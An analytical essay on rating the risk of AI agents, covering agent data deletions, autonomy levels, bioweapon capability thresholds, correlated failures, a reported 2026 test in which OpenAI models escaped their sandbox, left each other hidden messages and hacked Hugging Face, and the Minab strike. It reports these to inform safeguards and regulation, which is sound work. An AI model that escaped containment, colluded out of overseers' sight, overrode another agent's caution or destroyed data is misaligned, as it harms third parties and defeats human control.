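The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a similar case from September 2026, in which Claude Code allegedly deleted a developer's files. Checking each file for one second would have taken a person more than 13 hours. A person could still have prevented the loss by refusing a single command, but only if the request had shown how many files the command would delete.

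An agent can also make its first mistake worse. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent may take further actions based on a wrong decision. Abdelwahab argues that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. This generalisation comes from a company whose own interface had no undo function, and people under pressure also make things worse. Still, an agent can take many more wrong steps than a person before a colleague notices.

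Even a very reliable agent will make serious errors if it does enough work. Suppose an agent makes one serious error in every 10,000 tasks and a company gives it 1,000 tasks a day. The company should expect about one error every ten days, or 36 or 37 a year. If the errors are independent, any particular ten-day period has about a 63% chance of including at least one. A better model might cut the error rate to a tenth, but if the company then gives it ten times as much work, the expected number of errors stays the same.

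Thirty-six separate errors don't add up to a catastrophe, for the same reason that the bank's loan refusals don't. But each error has some chance of being much worse. Suppose one serious error in 1,000 destroys a company's databases and their backups. On average, that would happen about once every 27 years at a single company, but about once every ten days across 1,000 such companies.

### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

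Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion than the permissions argument requires. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, they argue that the risk to people rises as they give up control to AI agents, and that developers should not build fully autonomous ones.

Their scale has five levels. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it chooses tools and how to use them, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. People still decide which functions exist at these levels. At the fifth, they no longer set that limit, because the model writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints".

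Mitchell and colleagues examined how the benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, change as agents become more autonomous. Some benefits grow because the agent can do more of a user's work, but so do the risks to privacy, security and safety. Steps that look safe individually can combine in harmful ways. An agent that controls a computer the way a person does can also delete files or use a saved credit card without triggering any alarm. Developers can block particular functions, such as contact with outsiders, at the lower levels of autonomy, but an agent that writes its own code may find a route they did not foresee. The researchers found no clear benefit of full autonomy that would justify these risks.

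A false alarm in 1980 supports the case for human control. US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming, and bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example shows the value of a person who can say no, but those people also had independent information and enough time to use it. Crane had neither in the nine seconds when PocketOS lost its database.

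Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or correct for human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, will help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too.

Their argument rests on a review of research, products and news, not on measured failure rates. It also seems to draw the line in the wrong place for judging a deployment. The coding agent on the sealed test machine would be at the top of the scale, although it belongs in Class 1. An agent with one fixed function for sending wire transfers is lower on the scale, but it could empty a company's account. The researchers' example of an agent that drains a user's bank account has more to do with the agent's access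 than its autonomy.

Developers already give AI applications broad permissions. Eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored in 2025 could run arbitrary code. Technology companies were avoiding payment tools when Mitchell and colleagues wrote, but these tools have since multiplied. For a company whose agent can run arbitrary code, the practical question is how tightly controls outside the model restrict the code it writes.

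### The losses so far were small

None of the accidents came close to causing 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is a strong argument for the view that most applications are safe. Lemkin and PocketOS got their data back, and Amazon's service returned within a day. Even the loss of the television season, if the reports are accurate, affected only one production. On this view, agents with broad permissions cause expensive and embarrassing accidents that companies learn from.

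The reply is right about the record, but the agents in these cases could not have caused a catastrophe because they could reach only one inbox, one company's data or one production server. Each loss was close to the most that the agent's access allowed, as we would expect from the permissions argument. The accidents are therefore poor evidence about agents with access to a hospital network or a power grid.

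Organisations with more to lose may also have better safeguards. An electricity company probably has stricter access rules and more reliable backups than a small software business, so its agents may not fail as often as agents on a founder's laptop. But Amazon's two-person rule did not cover an agent that had inherited an engineer's access, which is a reason not to rely too much on this difference.

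Broad permissions therefore change the risk class of many deployments without making most of them catastrophic. An assessor who rated PocketOS's agent by its purpose, as a programming aid, might have put it in Class 1. One who had found the account-wide token would have seen that the agent could delete the customers' bookings, a loss that could plausibly cost more than $100,000. Because nobody was checking the agent's actions, that potential loss would put it in Class 2, which requires the company to have a tested way to undo mistakes. PocketOS would then have had to check beforehand whether its backups could survive a deletion.

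An ordinary agent reaches Class 4 only if it has access to something many people depend on, or to very many customers at once. The permissions argument means that an assessor has to check for such access in every deployment, though it doesn't establish that such access is common.

### Permissions can be cut, but do companies cut them?

Another reply is that the danger comes from careless setup, which companies can correct by applying least privilege. The accidents suggest that this would often have taken little effort. Railway already offered narrower tokens, and Replit separated its databases within days. On this view, the argument is a reason to configure agents properly, not to treat them as a special threat.

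This is largely correct, and it fits a method that rates deployments instead of models. Limits can fail, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. But they would prevent many ordinary accidents. It is unclear whether companies will set such limits before something goes wrong.

A survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers suggests that many don't. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that:

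- 70% let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier
- about three in ten would let an agent change a production environment, or run a security investigation, with nobody checking its work
- 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards
- 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes

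Three quarters of the organisations had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval. Similar numbers reported that an agent had accessed data it should not have seen, or started an action nobody had approved. These answers don't show how serious the events were, and a "warning sign" could be trivial.

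Most respondents thought it more important to restrict an AI system's access than to foresee every possible attack. But explicitly defining what an agent may do ranked last, with only a quarter choosing it as one of their two main controls. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top, although the accidents at Replit and in Yue's inbox show that instructions can fail. The ranking may understate support for restricting access, because containment from outside the AI also restricts access and ranked near the top. A company that chose containment and human oversight might still have a good list of permissions.

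Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio offers a plausible explanation for why agents keep broad permissions. Companies can't easily predict what a new agent will need, and nobody wants to interrupt work that is going well. They therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but in his experience "that day rarely comes". Illumio benefits if companies worry about this, but Railway's account of the PocketOS token describes the same problem from the provider's side. The customer had ended up with the broadest token because it was the easiest to create.

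The audit figure also matters for the low-risk argument. If about half of these organisations can't trace everything their agents do, they may not know about small cases of overreach that ended harmlessly. Those near misses would warn a company that an agent has too much access before it caused harm. A company that doesn't know about them has to rely on its inventory of permissions or wait for an accident large enough to notice.

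Providers can help by making the safe choice the default. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions now protects customers who have never thought about token scopes, whether the command comes from an agent, a script or an engineer. The delay can't undo a leak or a payment, so companies still have to restrict access to files and payments themselves.

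## Catastrophic risks that stakes and autonomy ratings miss

An assessor who listed what the agents at Replit and PocketOS could access would have found the danger beforehand. Such a list misses some catastrophic risks. A chatbot can help someone make a weapon without access to anything. Thousands of agents that are each harmless alone can fail on the same day. A model can get past the limits its developer set, and a person can approve a deadly mistake.

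### Weapons advice from a chatbot

Suppose a company offers a chatbot that answers science questions. It has no access to tools, accounts or private data, and the worst failure the company can think of is a wrong answer in someone's homework. The company would put it in Class 1.

That rating is wrong if the chatbot can give a stranger expert help with a biological weapon. The stranger would carry out every step, so the chatbot's lack of tools would not limit the harm. A careful assessor might think of this, because the worst outcome includes what a system could lead someone else to do. But few companies could tell whether that outcome is credible, because they would need biologists to judge the chatbot's answers. Every other company with a product built on the same model would have to repeat the work.

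The model's developer can do the tests once for all of them. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards whatever product it ends up in. California's legislators took a similar view when they left autonomy out of the weapons part of SB 53's definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

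| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-funded team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model can do | Help them significantly to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds |
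| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's safeguards | Filters that block dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users; constant attempts to defeat the filters; protection against theft of the model | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers on detecting the likeliest threats |

Theft matters because a thief could run the model without the filters. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, while California's definition starts at 50 deaths. A model below both thresholds could therefore still help someone kill more than 50 people.

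Placing a model above or below a threshold takes judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, reports that Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists needed for a new weapon. The review points out that such decisions depend heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it called its judgement about new weapons uncertain.

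Tests on a computer may also overstate what people can do in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone, which suggests the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

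AI assistance showed much weaker results when novices had to do the laboratory work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from three developers, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

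This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into capable virologists. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because only nine people finished. The true success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Models have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with one today.

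A threshold protects people only while its safeguards are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months and that Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026. Contractors are probably not the most likely attackers, but the case shows that a company can't assume its filters are on just because a policy requires them.

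A company that deploys a chatbot should therefore ask the developer which thresholds the model has crossed and whether the filters apply to the company's account. If they do, the shop's chatbot can stay in Class 1, since anyone could put the same questions to the same filtered model elsewhere. If a company is exempt from the filters, or runs its own copy of a powerful model without filters, the catastrophic outcome is credible until tests show otherwise, which puts the chatbot in Class 4.

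### Thousands of agents that fail together

Suppose 20,000 shops each use an agent to order stock, and all the agents run on the same model. An agent's worst mistake would cost its shop $60,000. Every shop would correctly put its agent in Class 1, but if all the agents made that mistake in one incident, the total loss would be $1.2 billion.

Whether this is a serious risk depends on why the agents fail. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of making its worst mistake on a given day. On average, 20 agents would fail each day, and the shops would lose a total of $1.2 million. If the failures were independent, the chance of 60 or more agents failing on the same day would be less than one in a trillion.

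Now suppose that a fraction β of each agent's risk comes from a cause that affects every agent at once, such as a bad update to the model. The chance that all 20,000 fail on a given day is then βp. If β is 10%, that chance is 0.01%, or about once every 27 years. The average loss is still $1.2 million a day, and each shop's own risk is unchanged. Nobody could detect the difference from a shop's records or from the average across all shops until the day all the agents failed together.

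These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on β. In the CrowdStrike outage, identical software failed on millions of machines at once, but no AI agents were involved. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated only 17 connected agents, all imaginary. The case that thousands of customers' agents could fail simultaneously therefore still rests on a calculation, though a plausible one.

Many copies of one model have gone wrong together on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a security test in which the company gave copies of a research model separate tasks and meant to keep them apart. The agents found a way to leave each other messages, then shared discoveries, divided up work and sometimes dropped their own tasks to help the group. One agent paused because it reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems, but another set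 a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

Unlike the shops' agents, which all made the same mistake independently, these agents influenced each other and got in each other's way. OpenAI had also reduced the model's safeguards for the test, so a stock-ordering agent would probably behave better. But an assessor can no longer assume that copies with separate jobs will fail independently.

A shop can't check for this because it doesn't know how many others use the same agent, so the software supplier or model provider has to do it. The supplier or provider should count the copies that share a model, instructions or updates, and multiply the worst loss from one copy by the number that could fail before anyone stopped them. It should also list any place where one agent can leave text that another will read. Releasing updates gradually, as in the earlier example of the supplier with 600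 customers, limits only the failures caused by a faulty update. All 20,000 agents might still misread the same strange prices on the busiest shopping day of the year.

### A test that escaped

The agents that left each other messages were several OpenAI models that the company was testing in July 2026 to see how well they could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test environment had no direct access to the internet, but the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, because they expected to find the test answers there.

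An assessor would have had trouble rating this system. It had no customers or commercial purpose, and the research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. A company that rates only its applications would have skipped it, and a company that did rate it would have found very few permissions in the inventory. The coding agent on the sealed test machine was rated Class 1 because it also had very few permissions, and that rating is sound only if the seal holds.

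The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They accessed credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

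The known harm was far below California's thresholds. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or software. The harm could have been greater, because many developers build on what Hugging Face distributes and a tampered file might have reached them.

Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected the intrusion and stopped it, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. An alert led OpenAI to investigate on July 19, and it connected its findings to the intrusion the next day.

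OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message system and other agents getting online when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July, the security team dealt with a related incident, but its leaders did not know how widely the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed.

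Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said the agents had not "gone rogue" but had cheated on a task. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the term fitted, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the test. Their disagreement makes little difference to a risk rating, because the agents went far beyond what OpenAI had authorised without anyone attacking or misleading them.

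The agents were also unusually persistent. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI found that its training may have made the problem worse, because it had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, which suggests the intrusion was not a fluke. Most companies' agents are much less capable of such an intrusion than a model in a hacking test with reduced safeguards, but OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

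A company should rate internal tests and tools the same way it rates products. If a model is good at finding security weaknesses, the assessor should also not assume that any limit in the inventory works until somebody has tested it. The assessor can trace the worst outcome twice, first with every limit working and then with the outermost one broken. In OpenAI's case, the second trace would have included the internet and everything the models could break into from there.

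Someone must also have a duty to stop the system when the monitoring tool sends an alert. OpenAI's tool sent one in June, but the staff who received it let the test run. Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the security company Abundant Security, suggested cutting the test environment off from the outside world completely. That is safer than a filtered connection, although it makes some tests harder to run.

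Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. It expects the threshold to apply first inside large AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety, even if that model never appeared in a product.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts range from 157 to at least 175. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, but the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by late November.

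The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest targets and cut planning from hours or days to minutes. Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents within Maven.

Under the classification described earlier, Maven's stakes alone put it in Class 4. Its autonomy rating would be low, because a person makes the final decision to strike. Many people would reserve the strictest safeguards for systems with both high stakes and high autonomy, which would exclude Maven.

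How much AI contributed to the strike is in dispute. In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the site was probably on a target list that analysts had compiled over many years. The analysts had missed the new walls and separate entrance in satellite images, and had also missed public information about the school. On this account, AI might have prevented the deaths, since even an internet search could have found the school. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) also holds the institution responsible and lists earlier US strikes that killed civilians by mistake.

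Later reports gave AI a larger role. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the inquiry had found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Some analysts had noticed the changes at the site, but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

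Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, The Next Web (2026) reported. He believed the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the decision.

Nearly everyone agrees that people failed to correct an old record. They disagree about whether the software and the speed of the campaign made the error harder to catch, and outsiders can't settle that while the inquiry remains secret. People also made targeting mistakes before AI. In 1988, the crew of a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

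A risk rating should focus on whether the person in charge could have noticed the mistake. An approver needs to see what an action will do, but the targeting database described the school as a military site. Time may also have been short. The US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Each review could have taken longer than that, because many people shared the work and had chosen many of the targets in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate.

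When a mistake could kill people, the approver needs evidence that did not come through the system under review. In Minab, this could have been a recent satellite image compared with an old one, or a search of public records. The file should also show when someone last checked the site.

Somebody should also compare the results with what the system predicted. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on protecting civilians, considers this more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He said that a military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse without such checks. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That should help if the AI reads sources the original analysts didn't, but not if it only rereads the same database.

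### Regulating uses, models or companies

Legislators have to decide which of these failures the law should prevent, and that choice largely determines whether they regulate particular uses of AI, models above some level of capability, or the companies that build the most advanced models.

The best argument for regulating how AI is used is that the same model can be harmless in a shop and deadly in a power grid. Hospital and electricity regulators already know what can go wrong in their fields, and they can act without restricting the shop. Anthropic's experience also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model often can't distinguish a dangerous request from an innocent one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* explains that people with bad intentions can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions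 blocked, which must have frustrated many honest scientists. A supplier of laboratory materials, by contrast, can ask who the customer is.

However, people who plan to make a weapon with AI won't register that plan as a use. Regulators who oversee uses of AI would have to block such plans at every supplier, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't check. These regulators would also have had no reason to look at OpenAI's test, which served no sector and had no users.

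Rules for models deal with the weapons problem much better. One set of tests and filters protects every product built on a model, and only the developer can easily provide them. However, it is hard to decide which models the rules should cover. California uses the amount of computing used in training, which regulators can measure before a model is finished but which is only a rough guide to danger. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a model with narrow expertise in biology or hacking could cause a disaster while being mediocre at everything else. Such a model might fall well below California's threshold. Testing directly for dangerous abilities would catch more such models, but Hong and colleagues' trial shows that test scores can be far from what people achieve in practice.

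Rules for models also can't prevent accidents that depend on a customer's setup. PocketOS lost access to its data because of a token with broad permissions and a missing delay, and testing the model more thoroughly would not have changed either.

The Hugging Face intrusion makes the strongest case for regulating companies. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible, so a check before release would have come too late. OpenAI's failures were mostly organisational, since staff saw warnings but did not connect them or stop the test. A regulator could require AI companies to secure their test environments, report escapes and give someone the authority to shut a test down. Some of this has begun. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law, applies to some internal uses of its models as well as released ones.

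Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. So it separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and would prefer outside bodies to judge whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it excuses the company from stricter promises, but the argument also supports rules that would bind both Anthropic and its competitors.

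The reply is that rules for a few large developers leave out nearly everyone who deploys AI. A hospital or electricity company can cause a catastrophe with a model even if its developer tested and secured it perfectly. Rules for companies can also become mere paperwork. For example, Anthropic's contractor chats went unfiltered despite a detailed safety policy.

Legislators can combine these approaches, and it makes sense to give each duty to whoever has the information to carry it out. Developers can test a model's capabilities and secure it before release, while the companies that deploy it can check permissions and approvals. However, businesses may then face overlapping rules, and each party may assume that another has done the checking. A deployer should therefore get the developer's test results in writing.

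None of this would necessarily have protected the children in Minab. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the Pentagon doesn't have to report its uses of AI in the public inventory. Rules for military AI would have to come from Congress, the armed forces or an international agreement.
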